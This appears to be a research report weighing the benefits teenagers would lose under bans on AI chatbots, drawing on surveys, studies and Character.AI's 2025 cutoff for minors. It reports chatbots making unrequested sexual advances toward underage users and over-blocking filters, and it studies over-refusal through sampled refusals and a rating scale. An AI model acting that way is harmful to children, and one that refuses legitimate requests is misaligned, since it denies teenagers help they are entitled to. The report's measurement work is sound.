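Even if a chatbot can't treat a teenager, it can tell her where to find help. Of the children in the census who had discussed feelings or problems with AI, 39 percent said a chatbot had given them information about where to get mental-health support. The share was 48 percent among those who felt lonely often or sometimes. Common Sense Media says this is a move in the right direction but lower than ideal for children who are struggling.

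The ideal share of children told where to find help is below 100 percent, because a boy who is annoyed about losing a football match doesn't need a counsellor's number. The more important figure is the share among children who needed help, but the census measured need only by asking about loneliness and happiness.

Some young people use chatbots alongside professional care, not just in place of it. In the second survey by McBain and colleagues, 27.7 percent of young people who had talked to a clinician about their mental health in the past six months had asked a chatbot for advice. Their figures imply that about 17 percent of the others had. The difference may just mean that people with more problems seek more help of every kind. But because most young people hadn't talked to a clinician, about 70 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for advice hadn't either.

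Adults who could help often don't know about these conversations. Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, 63.3 percent had told nobody, and 16.4 percent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Some asked only because it was private, but that privacy also means nobody else can correct a bad answer or notice that the same worry keeps coming back.

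A blanket ban would remove the chatbot's referrals along with its advice. If about 32 percent of children aged 9 to 17 have discussed feelings or problems with AI, and 39 percent of those have received information about support, then about 12 percent of all children that age have received such information. Common Sense Media did not report how many of them went on to contact anyone.

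## What do teenagers gain from creative use and from asking for information?

Far more teenagers use AI for fun, for making things and for looking things up than for talking about their feelings. The benefits of these uses are hard to measure, because stories aren't scored like exams and teenagers who ask a question, such as whether a mole looks normal, rarely report what happened afterwards.

### What teenagers make

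Common Sense Media's census counted making images, apps, videos, stories and music with AI as creating things. That category includes a boy who types "a dragon made of sushi" into an image generator and has a picture ten seconds later. It also includes a girl building an app with ChatGPT, who may spend a week finding out why the save button doesn't work.

Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, used language models to sort 11,083 posts about AI from r/teenagers, a Reddit forum, and found that 14.1 percent were mainly about creativity. The posters tended to judge AI-made work by how much effort and expression a person had put into it. One objected to generating a whole picture "with no effort" but accepted AI for references and effects. Reddit posters may not be typical, but their test is sensible for an analyst to use, since someone who makes a picture by typing one sentence may enjoy it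 but has probably learned little about drawing.

Role-play takes more effort. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) observed Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform, for eight months up to March 2025. They analysed 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves, and grouped 148 other posts by under-18s according to what the writers were doing and why.

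Half of the members who introduced themselves gave an age between 13 and 17. About a third gave no age, so the share among those who did is about 74 percent, although the paper reports it as half. Of the 2,110 members under 18, 59 percent said they had created a character, which means writing a description and a greeting for the model to follow. One 14-year-old who loved theatre had invented a troupe of unhinged travelling actors.

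Blake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of engagement:

| Kind | What the teenager wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | To calm down or let something out | A Percy Jackson character for comfort during periods; reassurance before a maths test |
| Exploration | To invent things and test limits | A long fantasy adventure; teasing a character to see how it replies |
| Transformation | To work through an experience or try out an identity | A trio of "fake friends" who exclude the user; a "closeted transgender therapist" |

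The same teenager can want all of these. One 14-year-old had used characters for role-play, for venting and for causing chaos.

One member credited the characters with helping them finish a story that ran to three books, and others said role-play had improved their writing or given them ideas for stories on Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction. But Blake and colleagues didn't measure anyone's writing, and people who join a fan server are the ones most likely to praise the product. The member who finished three books might have written them without a chatbot. Blake, who works as a children's author and for a creative technology company, acknowledges being especially alert to creativity and play.

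The posts describe a service whose filters wrongly blocked some content and missed some that was harmful. Members complained that the filters interrupted fantasy violence and slapstick punches, even though Call of Duty was among their favourite games. Characters also made romantic or sexual advances that users hadn't asked for, sometimes towards personas under 18. Many of these users wanted an adventure or a friend instead.

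### Does AI make young people's work more original?

The experiment closest to teenage story-writing involved younger children. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, asked 40 Chinese pupils aged 7 to 12 to create two stories each. The pupils sketched one story on paper and told it aloud or wrote it down. For the other, they used an AI program that suggested keywords for each paragraph and illustrated the result but left the storytelling to them. Five experts rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing which had involved AI.

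Among the 38 children who finished stories both on paper and with AI, the figures imply that scores were about 0.27 points higher on average with AI (margin of error roughly 0.05 to 0.49). The third with the lowest paper scores gained 0.81 points overall and 1.29 on creativity. The third with the highest paper scores lost 0.29 points, mainly because their stories became less coherent and less well structured. Fan and colleagues conclude that the program supported weaker storytellers but constrained stronger ones.

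Some of that pattern would probably have appeared without AI. A child who lands in the bottom third may just have had a bad day, and will tend to do better on any second story. Fan and colleagues showed that disagreement between raters couldn't explain the whole pattern, but they had no separate earlier test of each child's ability, so they couldn't rule out bad days as a partial cause. They also measured the stories rather than what the children could do afterwards.

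Adults show a similar pattern. Fan and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which about 300 adults wrote short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative and enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained over 10 percent in novelty. But the AI-assisted stories were more like one another, so a chatbot can improve each writer's story while making a class's stories less varied.

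Stories that AI writes alone are especially similar to one another. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people and AI systems wrote stories and then revised them. The human stories got lower ratings but varied far more. Revising the AI stories made them slightly more diverse, but mostly changed the wording rather than the plot.

The effect of losing access matters more for a ban. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes an experiment in which 61 university students did creative tasks every day for a week, with or without ChatGPT, and had a follow-up a month later. Without ChatGPT, the students who had used it lost their creative advantage, but their ideas stayed more alike. If teenagers respond in the same way, a ban would remove the benefit at once, while the similarity would take longer to fade. This is only a hint, because the sample was small and the participants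 were adults in a laboratory. Contractor and Reyes found that AI-generated text was detectable in essays that students wrote with ChatGPT but not in those they wrote without it a week later. Their test did not measure whether the students' ideas were similar.

Better work and varied ideas can go together. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment by Bocconi University and OpenAI economists, in which over 1,000 first-year students wrote marketing advice for the university shop. Access to ChatGPT raised their marks by almost a full point out of five and made their answers more like those of experts. A short exercise in reasoning about cause and effect had no effect on marks but led students to more distinctive ideas. Students given both ChatGPT and the exercise got the higher marks and kept the variety. However, OpenAI has an interest in this result, and marketing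 advice is very different from fiction such as a vampire romance.

How much sameness harms a teenager depends on what the work is for. An applicant whose college essay resembles 500 others may be worse off, but a girl who writes a story for her best friend loses nothing if a stranger has written a similar one. An analyst should therefore count similarity mainly as a harm to readers and competitors, separately from the writer's own gain.

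### When is an answer worth having?

When Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 whom they would ask first about their health or body, 73 percent chose a trusted adult and 12 percent chose a chatbot. Chatbots were the first choice of 19 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds and 27 percent of daily AI users. But the question covered health in general, and a teenager who would ask a parent about a sprained ankle might not ask them about contraception.

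Suppose a fourteen-year-old has sudden pain in one testicle and is too embarrassed to tell his mother. The testicle may have twisted and cut off its own blood supply, which surgeons usually need to fix within about six hours. If a chatbot correctly tells him to go to hospital and he goes, it may have saved the testicle if he would otherwise have waited until morning. It has added little if he would otherwise have searched for the symptom online, because he would probably have found the same advice.

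The benefit across many such questions can be written as:

extra good decisions = questions × share who act on the answer × (accuracy of the chatbot − accuracy of the alternative)

If 100 teenagers ask a question and half act on the answer, a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time produces 5 more good decisions than a search engine that is right 80 percent of the time. If their only alternative is a guess that is right 40 percent of the time, the chatbot produces 25 more. If the chatbot is less accurate than the alternative, the ban increases the number of good decisions. This assumes that teenagers would act on either source equally often. The formula also counts every decision equally, so an analyst should calculate urgent questions separately from minor ones, such as those about acne.

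A chatbot can be much more accurate in a test than when people use it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults what might be wrong in invented medical cases and where to seek help. Some had a chatbot, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. The language models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the cases directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. They were also no better at choosing where to seek help, partly because they often left out details the models needed.

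Bean and colleagues tested adults using models from 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But there is little reason to expect a frightened fourteen-year-old to describe symptoms more fully than an adult. Teenagers may also be slow to question a wrong answer. Only 35 percent of the children in the census knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones, and 51 percent had heard from their school how to judge whether information from AI is accurate.

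Decisions about the future are less urgent, and only 5 percent of children would ask a chatbot about them first, while 75 percent would ask a trusted adult and 14 percent a friend. For most teenagers, a chatbot is therefore a second opinion on their future, so they would probably lose less without it. Black and Latino AI users are more likely than white users to have asked for such advice (56 and 58 percent, against 44 percent), so a larger share of them would lose it.

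Some of these questions have correct answers. A student can check whether a veterinary course requires chemistry, and a researcher can score a chatbot on a hundred similar questions. Advice on whether the student should become a vet is much harder to score, and so is everyday social advice. One teenager in Zhu's sample followed a chatbot's suggestion during an awkward moment on a date, then returned to Reddit to warn others not to do the same. If anything, the teenager would have been better off ignoring the suggestion.

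The evidence is better for learning about an unfamiliar subject. Undergraduates studied by Contractor and Reyes learned more with ChatGPT, partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. This is closer to how a curious teenager might use a chatbot in their own time than a maths worksheet is, though the students had a set task and a time limit.

### Is practice with AI a benefit in itself?

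A teenager who uses chatbots now may be better at using them at university or work. She might learn to give enough context, notice when an answer is too vague, and check a claim before relying on it. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI judged its effect on their scores far more accurately than those who hadn't, which gives this idea a little support.

But use alone doesn't seem to teach children how AI works. Common Sense Media found that most children overestimate what AI can do, including most of those who think they know a lot about it.

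Teenagers can learn some of the useful skills without a chatbot. The reasoning exercise at Bocconi did not involve AI, but it improved what students produced with ChatGPT. A school could teach something similar under a ban. Companies also replace their models so quickly that habits suited to one product may be useless by the time a fourteen-year-old starts work.

A ban until 18 would postpone practice with chatbots rather than prevent it, so the loss is the value of a head start. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who began at 14 with similar people who began at 18, some years after both groups had access. Comparing the wages of adults who use AI at work with those of colleagues who don't would be misleading, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

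### How far should enjoyment count?

One Character.AI user had three soldiers from Call of Duty open a bakery, just for fun. An hour spent this way has some value even if the user learns nothing. Adults watch films and football matches without expecting to learn from them, and an estimate that gave teenagers' fun no value would imply that they would lose nothing if every game were banned.

There is good reason not to count all of it as a loss, however, because teenagers have other ways to enjoy themselves. Of the under-18s on the Discord server, 37 percent named Roblox as a favourite game and 19 percent named Minecraft. A boy who swaps an hour of role-play for an hour of Minecraft loses only the extra enjoyment he would have got from the role-play.

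Heavy use can also be a poor guide to enjoyment. In the census, 20 percent of AI users, and 42 percent of daily users, said it would be somewhat or very hard to go without AI for a month. Common Sense Media treats this as a sign of dependency, but it could equally be a sign that they like using AI, since a keen reader would also find a month without books hard. Some of these children may also have been thinking of needing AI for homework.

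It would be better to ask a teenager the next day whether she is glad she spent the time that way. If she is, the hour counts as a benefit, minus the enjoyment she would have had from doing something else. If she stayed up until three and regrets it, the lost sleep counts as a harm. An analyst who includes that harm shouldn't also reduce the value of the fun she had before midnight, because that would count the lost sleep twice.

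### Which gains have a usable effect size?

Only learning about a new subject has an effect size that an analyst could use in an estimate for teenagers, and it was measured in undergraduates. Their gain of 0.21 standard deviations a week later is a reasonable provisional value for a sixteen-year-old who studies a topic seriously, but not for one who asks a quick question.

The 0.27-point difference in Fan and colleagues' experiment applies to children's stories made with a purpose-built program, so it can't be used to estimate the benefit of a teenager's role-play or to show a lasting gain in skill. For originality, there is evidence that AI helps weaker writers more and makes work more similar overall, but not of how large these effects would be for teenagers. The estimated benefit of health answers should be a range that includes zero, since the adults with chatbots did no better than those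 without. There is no usable effect size for practice with AI or for enjoyment.

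## What do teenagers do when access is removed, and who has least to fall back on?

A teenager who loses a chatbot may be able to get some of the same help elsewhere. She might ask her brother to explain quadratic equations, tell a friend about a row at home, or switch to a different chatbot. She might also just go without. The net loss depends on how many teenagers find a replacement and how good it is:

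net loss = forgone benefit × (1 − share who find a replacement × quality of the replacement)

A quality of 1 means the replacement is as good as the chatbot. Suppose a class loses chatbot explanations that were raising its exam results by 0.2 standard deviations. If 70 percent of the pupils find a source that is 80 percent as good, the class ends up about 0.09 standard deviations worse off. If only 20 percent do, the loss is about 0.17. If everyone goes to a teacher who explains better than the chatbot, quality is above 1 and the class gains from the ban.

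Some teenagers will keep their access by giving a false age. They lose nothing, but the ban doesn't protect them either.

### Character.AI after November 2025

Character.AI's ban is the most useful case because it took open-ended chat away from many teenagers at a known time, though the exact number is unknown. The chief executive said fewer than 10 percent of users gave an age under 18, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. The app had grown to more than 20 million users, according to Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, so perhaps 2 million people had said they were minors. The true number may well be higher, since half of the members who introduced themselves on the company's Discord server said they were 13 to 17, although people who join a fan server may be younger than other users.

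The company ended access in stages, starting with a cap of two hours a day that was due to shrink before the cut-off on 25 November (Fortune, 2025). The heaviest users kept an hour a day for longer, according to Dr. Web's *Teens weinen tagelang um ihre KI-Freunde*, a German summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. One sixteen-year-old in Ontario had been spending five to eight hours a day with his chatbots, so even the first cap would have removed most of his use.

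On the day teenagers lost open-ended chat, Character.ai gave them a replacement called Stories. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares it to a choose-your-own-adventure game. The player picks two or three characters and a genre, writes or generates a premise, and makes choices as the AI tells the story. This could replace part of a fantasy role-play, but it doesn't let a girl tell a character about her day. Before the ban, users spent far less time on the app's other features than on chat, which suggests those features were poor substitutes. Stories may do better, but the company doesn't seem to have published how many former chat users took it up.

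Many teenagers were upset to lose access. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), which also summarises the Journal's reporting, quotes one who had cried for days and a thirteen-year-old who said she was losing her memories with the bots. Another used the app for comfort when they couldn't talk to friends or a therapist. Of the three, only the last described a need that someone else would now have to meet.

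Teenagers explained their objections more fully on Reddit. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected posts from 260 forums and used a language model to pick out those that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written. They analysed quotations from 3,930 posts about several products, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. Some users complained that age restrictions worked as if sexual content were the only use that mattered, when many teenagers used the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. One suggested sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Another had used an app to manage their mental health and could no longer get in because they were a minor.

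Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that users could want stronger protection for minors and still see abrupt, total restrictions as harmful. In their sample, one user's chatbot continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage, the sort of exchange that led to the restrictions. The sample can't show how common either view is. The researchers inferred ages from the text, and because they searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, teenagers who easily found something else to do would rarely appear.

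### Where did they go?

Some users moved to smaller companion sites, and developers sought them out. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives after the ban. A Canadian developer who launched a site in January 2026 said he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI, and put his core users at roughly 16 to 25. A developer in London said his first 10,000 users came from posting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. By his account, his platform later reached 100,000 users, who skewed young, but he collected no data on age, and it isn't clear how many joined because of the ban. A third site, launched in March, had nearly 400 users.

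These figures show there was a market for replacements, but we can't use them to estimate what share of banned teenagers moved. The developers supplied the numbers themselves, and none of them knew how many users were minors who had lost access elsewhere. Web traffic doesn't help much either. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reports that Character.AI's site was getting about 184 million visits a month around the time of the ban, but adults made many of those visits, and a later fall could have several causes.

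The teenagers who did move may have ended up in more danger than before, in ways they couldn't see, even if the new platform gave them just as much comfort. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that many of these platforms required no proof of age beyond a ticked box, and that some offered characters built around incest, coercion or self-harm. Developers could read private conversations, including on a site that told users its chats were encrypted.

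Even a little displacement of this kind can undo much of a ban's protection. Suppose 100 teenagers lose access to a service and 20 of them move to one where a harmful exchange is three times as likely. If the other 80 stop using companions altogether, the group still has 60 percent of the original harm (20 × 3 ÷ 100). The tripling is an assumption, because nobody has measured the difference in risk. If most teenagers moved to a general-purpose assistant with good protections instead, the ban would prevent much more of the harm.

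There also seems to be no reliable count of how many teenagers stayed on Character.AI by passing as adults. The company introduced a model that estimates a user's age partly from the characters they choose. Megan Garcia, whose son's death led to the first lawsuit against the company, said at the time that its plan for checking ages was meaningless unless it explained how the checks would work (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). Age checks can also put off people who might have passed them. One user in the Reddit study left a platform that asked to verify their face because they feared being hacked or identified.

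No published study appears to have followed a representative group of Character.AI's teenage users from before the cut-off to after it. Pew's survey took place shortly before the ban and Common Sense Media's census four months after, but they asked different questions of different children, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the ban's effect. Researchers may also have limited time to use the company's own records. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reported the company's bankruptcy in October. Bankruptcy makes the future of the service and its data uncertain, though it doesn't necessarily close the service or destroy the data.

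### Earlier cut-offs

Italy provides an older case with better data, though on adults. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of over 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, both searches for and use of tools that get round internet blocks rose.

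The programmers may have recovered quickly because they learned to manage without ChatGPT, or because they regained access to it. The evidence on circumvention makes the second explanation plausible for at least some of them. If it is correct, the recovery is weak evidence of what would happen under a ban that people obeyed.

The effect also seems to have depended on experience. In a later analysis of over 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban briefly raised the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' work, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. That fits the Turkish trial, in which pupils did worse in an exam after practising with plain GPT-4. A fifteen-year-old learning algebra is more like the less experienced programmers, but the study covered adults writing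 code, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT made more mistakes than current models do.

In another case, in February 2023, Replika removed its companions' erotic role-play feature, shortly after the Italian authority had acted against the app over risks to minors. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and that those who felt this way were more likely to mourn the old companion and value the new one less. They grieved even though much of the support was still available, since they could still talk to the companion about their day or their worries.

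Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The government said in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This is more than the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so some children must have had several accounts, and some accounts may have been dormant. The figure shows that companies acted, but not how many children stopped using social media, because a child who opened a new account with a false age would still count towards the total.

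Displacement may work differently for chatbots than for social networks. If most of a girl's friends leave Instagram, she has less reason to get round a ban because she has fewer friends to talk to there, whereas a chatbot is just as useful to her after her friends stop using it. But a teenager banned from companion chatbots can often switch legally to a general-purpose assistant, while one banned from all the large social networks has fewer legal alternatives.

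### Distress is not the same as lost help

Several experts worried more about how abruptly Character.AI cut off access than about the ban itself. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that some children might feel as though their best friend had died, and could be at risk of self-harm. She asked California's health department to alert parents. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted a slower withdrawal and more help reaching clinicians, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI had warned users of the change and offered lists of other forums and mental-health resources. Nobody seems to have counted how many teenagers came to harm or felt better in the following weeks.

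This distress is a real harm of a ban, but it doesn't measure how much help teenagers lost. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. An outage of a few hours removes very little help, so the panic is better evidence of attachment than of the value of the conversations. People can also find a chatbot hard to give up when it no longer does them any good. According to Dr. Web, a 34-year-old user welcomed the ban on minors because he couldn't stop chatting himself, even though he no longer enjoyed it.

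Teenagers can also lose useful help without being visibly upset. A boy who used a chatbot twice a month to check whether a rash needed a doctor won't cry when he loses access, but he may lose more than someone who misses a favourite chatbot character for a week.

Distress and forgone benefit also last for different lengths of time. Losing access distresses teenagers who are already attached, and for most of them the distress probably fades. Ending access gradually would reduce the distress but not the forgone benefit, which recurs for as long as the ban lasts and extends to children who were too young to have used the service before. A girl who turns 13 in 2027 will have no character to mourn, but she may still miss the chance to rehearse a difficult conversation. An analyst should therefore count distress once, for current users, and forgone benefit every year, for everyone the ban covers.

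Moving to an equivalent service doesn't always prevent the grief. One user in the Reddit study said they could recreate a character elsewhere but it wouldn't feel like the same companion. Someone who wants help with French verbs is unlikely to mind which chatbot provides it, so switching should work better for homework than for relationships.

### Whom would they ask instead?

Most children would rather ask a person than a chatbot. In its census, Common Sense Media (2026) asked children whom they would choose to turn to first for four kinds of help.

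| Kind of help | Trusted adult | Friend | Chatbot | No one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork or homework | 58% | 15% | 23% | 2% |
| Health or body | 73% | 8% | 12% | 5% |
| Decisions about the future | 75% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 32% | 5% | 5% |

For feelings, 88 percent would go first to an adult or a friend, so most children seem to have someone in mind, which offers supporters of bans some reassurance. But the question asked whom they would go to "if given the choice", so it measured preference rather than access. A girl who would most like to talk to her school counsellor counts under "trusted adult" even if the next appointment is three weeks away. The question also asked only for a first choice. A boy who would go to his mother first about most things might still use a chatbot for something he can't tell her.

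About one child in ten would go first to a chatbot or to no one about their feelings. If a child in the "no one" group does confide in a chatbot, a ban is unlikely to send that child to a parent. These children are easy to overlook because they didn't choose a chatbot as their first source of help.

Lonely and unhappy children are more likely to turn to a chatbot first about their feelings. Among children who are often lonely, 14 percent would do so, compared with 3 percent of those who are hardly ever or never lonely. The gap is wider between children who rate their happiness at 6 or below out of 10 (16 percent) and those who rate it at 9 or 10 (2 percent). Even among the loneliest and unhappiest children, most would still choose a person.

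More children would have to change their habits for schoolwork than for anything else. Thirty-eight percent of 16- and 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot first, compared with 14 percent of those aged 9 to 12, perhaps because parents can help more easily with younger children's work. Still, most pupils who use AI for schoolwork think they could manage without it. Sixteen percent agreed that they find it difficult to start or finish homework without it, and 62 percent disagreed. Among those who use it for schoolwork every day, 28 percent agreed.

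### Who has least to fall back on?

The census shows large differences by household income in what children use AI for, but hardly any in whom they would prefer to ask.

| | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users who have discussed feelings or problems with it | 49% | 35% | 28% |
| AI users who have practised conversations or social skills | 54% | 40% | 30% |
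| AI users who have asked about their health or body | 65% | 58% | 48% |
| All children who would ask a chatbot first about feelings | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| All children who would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork | 24% | 22% | 23% |

One explanation is that poorer children want to talk to a person just as much but can't always find one who is available, qualified or affordable. In that case, they would lose more than richer children under a ban. Another explanation is that their parents object less. McClain and colleagues found that parents in the poorest households were the most willing to let a teenager seek emotional support from a chatbot. Poorer children might then use chatbots more even if they had just as many people to talk to.

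Ethnic differences show why heavy chatbot use shouldn't be taken as evidence that teenagers lack human help. McClain and colleagues found that 21 percent of Black teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13 percent of Hispanic and 8 percent of White teenagers. Yet in the census, Black children were the most likely to say they would take their feelings to a trusted adult first, at 68 percent, compared with 56 percent of White and 53 percent of Hispanic children. The census had fewer than 200 Black respondents, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it provides no evidence that Black teenagers turn to chatbots because they have no adults they trust.

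The Hispanic children may have less to fall back on for schoolwork, since 51 percent would ask an adult first, compared with 62 percent of White children. Some parents may not speak enough English to explain an assignment, though neither survey tested this. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 38 percent of Black teenagers and 32 percent of Hispanic teenagers called chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, compared with 22 percent of White teenagers. Black and Hispanic teenagers were also more likely to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (18 and 16 percent, compared with 6 percent). They would therefore lose more from a ban if that help teaches them something, but could gain more if it mostly supplies answers.

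Many teenagers have no professional help or intensive tutoring to fall back on. In the US government's 2022 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, more than 40 percent of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year had received no mental-health treatment. The School Pulse Panel, a federal survey of public schools, found in December 2022 that most schools offered some kind of tutoring, but only about one pupil in ten received the intensive kind. These figures don't show how many teenagers without such help use a chatbot instead, or whether they get anything useful from it.

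There is much less direct evidence on LGBTQ, disabled and rural teenagers. The census and Pew's survey broke down their results by sex, ethnicity and income, but not by sexuality, disability or type of area. An analyst has to combine small studies of chatbot use with separate figures on access to care.

The small studies suggest that chatbots can give LGBTQ teenagers a kind of help that could be hard to replace. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. A teenager who isn't ready to come out can't easily ask a parent or a school friend for the same practice. A helpline like the one the Trevor Project runs for LGBTQ young people might provide some of it. The charity's 2024 national survey found that half of the LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24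 who had wanted mental-health care in the past year had been unable to get it. But the survey recruited volunteers, and it didn't measure what they would lose without chatbots. Chatbots can also fail these users, some of whom complained in the Reddit study that characters ignored the gender or sexual orientation they had specified.

Disabled pupils may lose help that they have adapted to their needs. In *Teens in the AI Era*, Common Sense Media's separate survey about schoolwork, many of the teenagers with formal support plans had adjusted an AI tool to suit them. Ordinary software can, for example, read a text aloud, but it is harder to replace explanations that the pupil can keep asking for in simpler words.

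Rural teenagers often live far from specialist care. In an earlier study, *Growth and Distribution of Child Psychiatrists in the United States* (2019), McBain and colleagues found that 70 percent of American counties had no child psychiatrist in 2016. Video appointments have since made distance matter less. Rural teenagers may also have slower internet connections and use chatbots less, so they would not necessarily lose the most from a ban.

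### Two readings of heavy use

Children who struggle tend to use AI more. In the census, 56 percent of those who find it hard to stay focused on school assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45 percent of the rest. The gaps were similar for children who find maths hard to learn or who struggle to keep going with something challenging. Children in poorer households use AI more for personal matters. Among AI users, 34 percent of these children showed at least one of Common Sense Media's signs of dependency, compared with 22 percent in the richest group.

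These children could lose the most under a ban. A pupil who can't follow the lesson, can't afford a tutor and has parents on night shifts has good reason to ask a chatbot every evening. She might well agree that she finds homework difficult without it, which is one of those signs.

But chatbots could also be keeping these children from better help. If a pupil's homework always looks right, his teacher may never notice that he needs extra lessons. Chatbots can also get in the way of friendships. One user in the Reddit study said that a chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. If so, a ban could be unpleasant for the heaviest users and still leave them better off, provided someone notices they need help.

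Both readings are probably true of some teenagers, and the amount of time a teenager spends with a chatbot doesn't show which one applies. Suppose two boys each talk to a chatbot for two hours a night. The first has nobody else, so after a ban he spends his evenings alone. The second has been ignoring messages from his friends, and after the ban he starts to answer them. The first boy has a large net loss, while the second has a gain.

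Researchers could tell the two boys apart by asking what each did on the evenings after the cut-off, but only if they had recruited both beforehand. Without that data, an analyst should calculate the heavy users' loss twice, once assuming they find almost no replacement and once assuming they find something better than the chatbot. Averaging heavy and light users together would hide the loss among heavy users, for whom the answer matters most.

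## How can a loss that nobody reports be measured?

The easier case is a context-sensitive policy, because reviewers can judge a random sample of the refusals in the company's logs. If 60 of 400 refusals to teenage accounts turn out to have stopped legitimate help, the wrongful share is 15 percent, with a margin of error of 3.5 points:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) = 0.035

That 15 percent is a share of refusals, but it is easily mistaken for a share of legitimate requests. If the company refused 20,000 of a million requests from teenagers in a month, about 3,000 of those refusals would have been wrongful. If 900,000 of the requests it answered were legitimate, the policy would have blocked only 0.3 percent of legitimate requests. Critics of the policy will probably quote the 15 percent figure, while the company will probably quote 0.3 percent.

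Some replies fall between an answer and a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse less, includes a five-point scale that human raters could use. A 1 is a direct answer, and a 2 is a hedged or partial answer that may include a safe alternative. At 5, the chatbot refuses even safe requests close to the original one, scolds the user or ends the conversation.

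ChatGPT for Teens would be a good place to start measuring this loss. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed separate experiences for minors but asked for evidence that OpenAI's safety commitments work. A sample of refusals would show how much legitimate help the safeguards block.

Under a ban there are no refusals to sample, so researchers have to estimate the loss indirectly. They could do so in at least five ways.

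### Comparing states before and after a law

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Researchers could survey teenagers there and in states without such a law, both before that date and some months after it, and compare the changes:

effect = (New York after − New York before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose the share of teenagers who get emotional support from a chatbot falls from 12 to 10 percent in New York and rises from 12 to 13 percent elsewhere. The law's estimated effect is a fall of 3 percentage points, because the share in New York would presumably have risen by 1 point without it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It estimates the average effect on all teenagers in the state, including those who never used a chatbot and those who got past the age check.

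The main risk is that New York would have changed differently even without a ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky's work on Italy's ChatGPT ban is the best example of how to check for this, though it studied adult programmers. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they estimated a separate effect for each day around the ban, including three days before it. If Italian programmers had already been diverging from the comparison group, those early estimates would probably have shown it. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, they also ran the analysis on April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when any apparent effect would have been false. They also corrected for testing many outcomes, since about one in twenty will look significant by chance. A study of teenagers that covers homework, health, feelings and stories would need the same correction.

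New York is a messier case than Italy because its "before" period already includes an older law on AI companions. According to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, since November 2025 operators have had to tell users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human.

The comparison states are changing too. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) lists Georgia, Oregon and Washington among the states with similar laws, and most of California's new duties start in July 2027. Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that other states could copy New York or California when their legislatures reconvene. Companies may also find it simpler to change their chatbots nationwide. Teenagers in the comparison states would then lose the same features, and the law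 would seem to have had no effect.

New Yorkers aged 18 and 19 could serve as a second comparison group, because the law covers only minors. Subtracting their change from the change among minors would remove the effect of anything else that happened to all young people in the state. The comparison would be imperfect, since age checks will mistake some 18-year-olds for minors. But under a national ban, such as the one in the GUARD Act, researchers would have to rely on this kind of comparison because every state would be affected.

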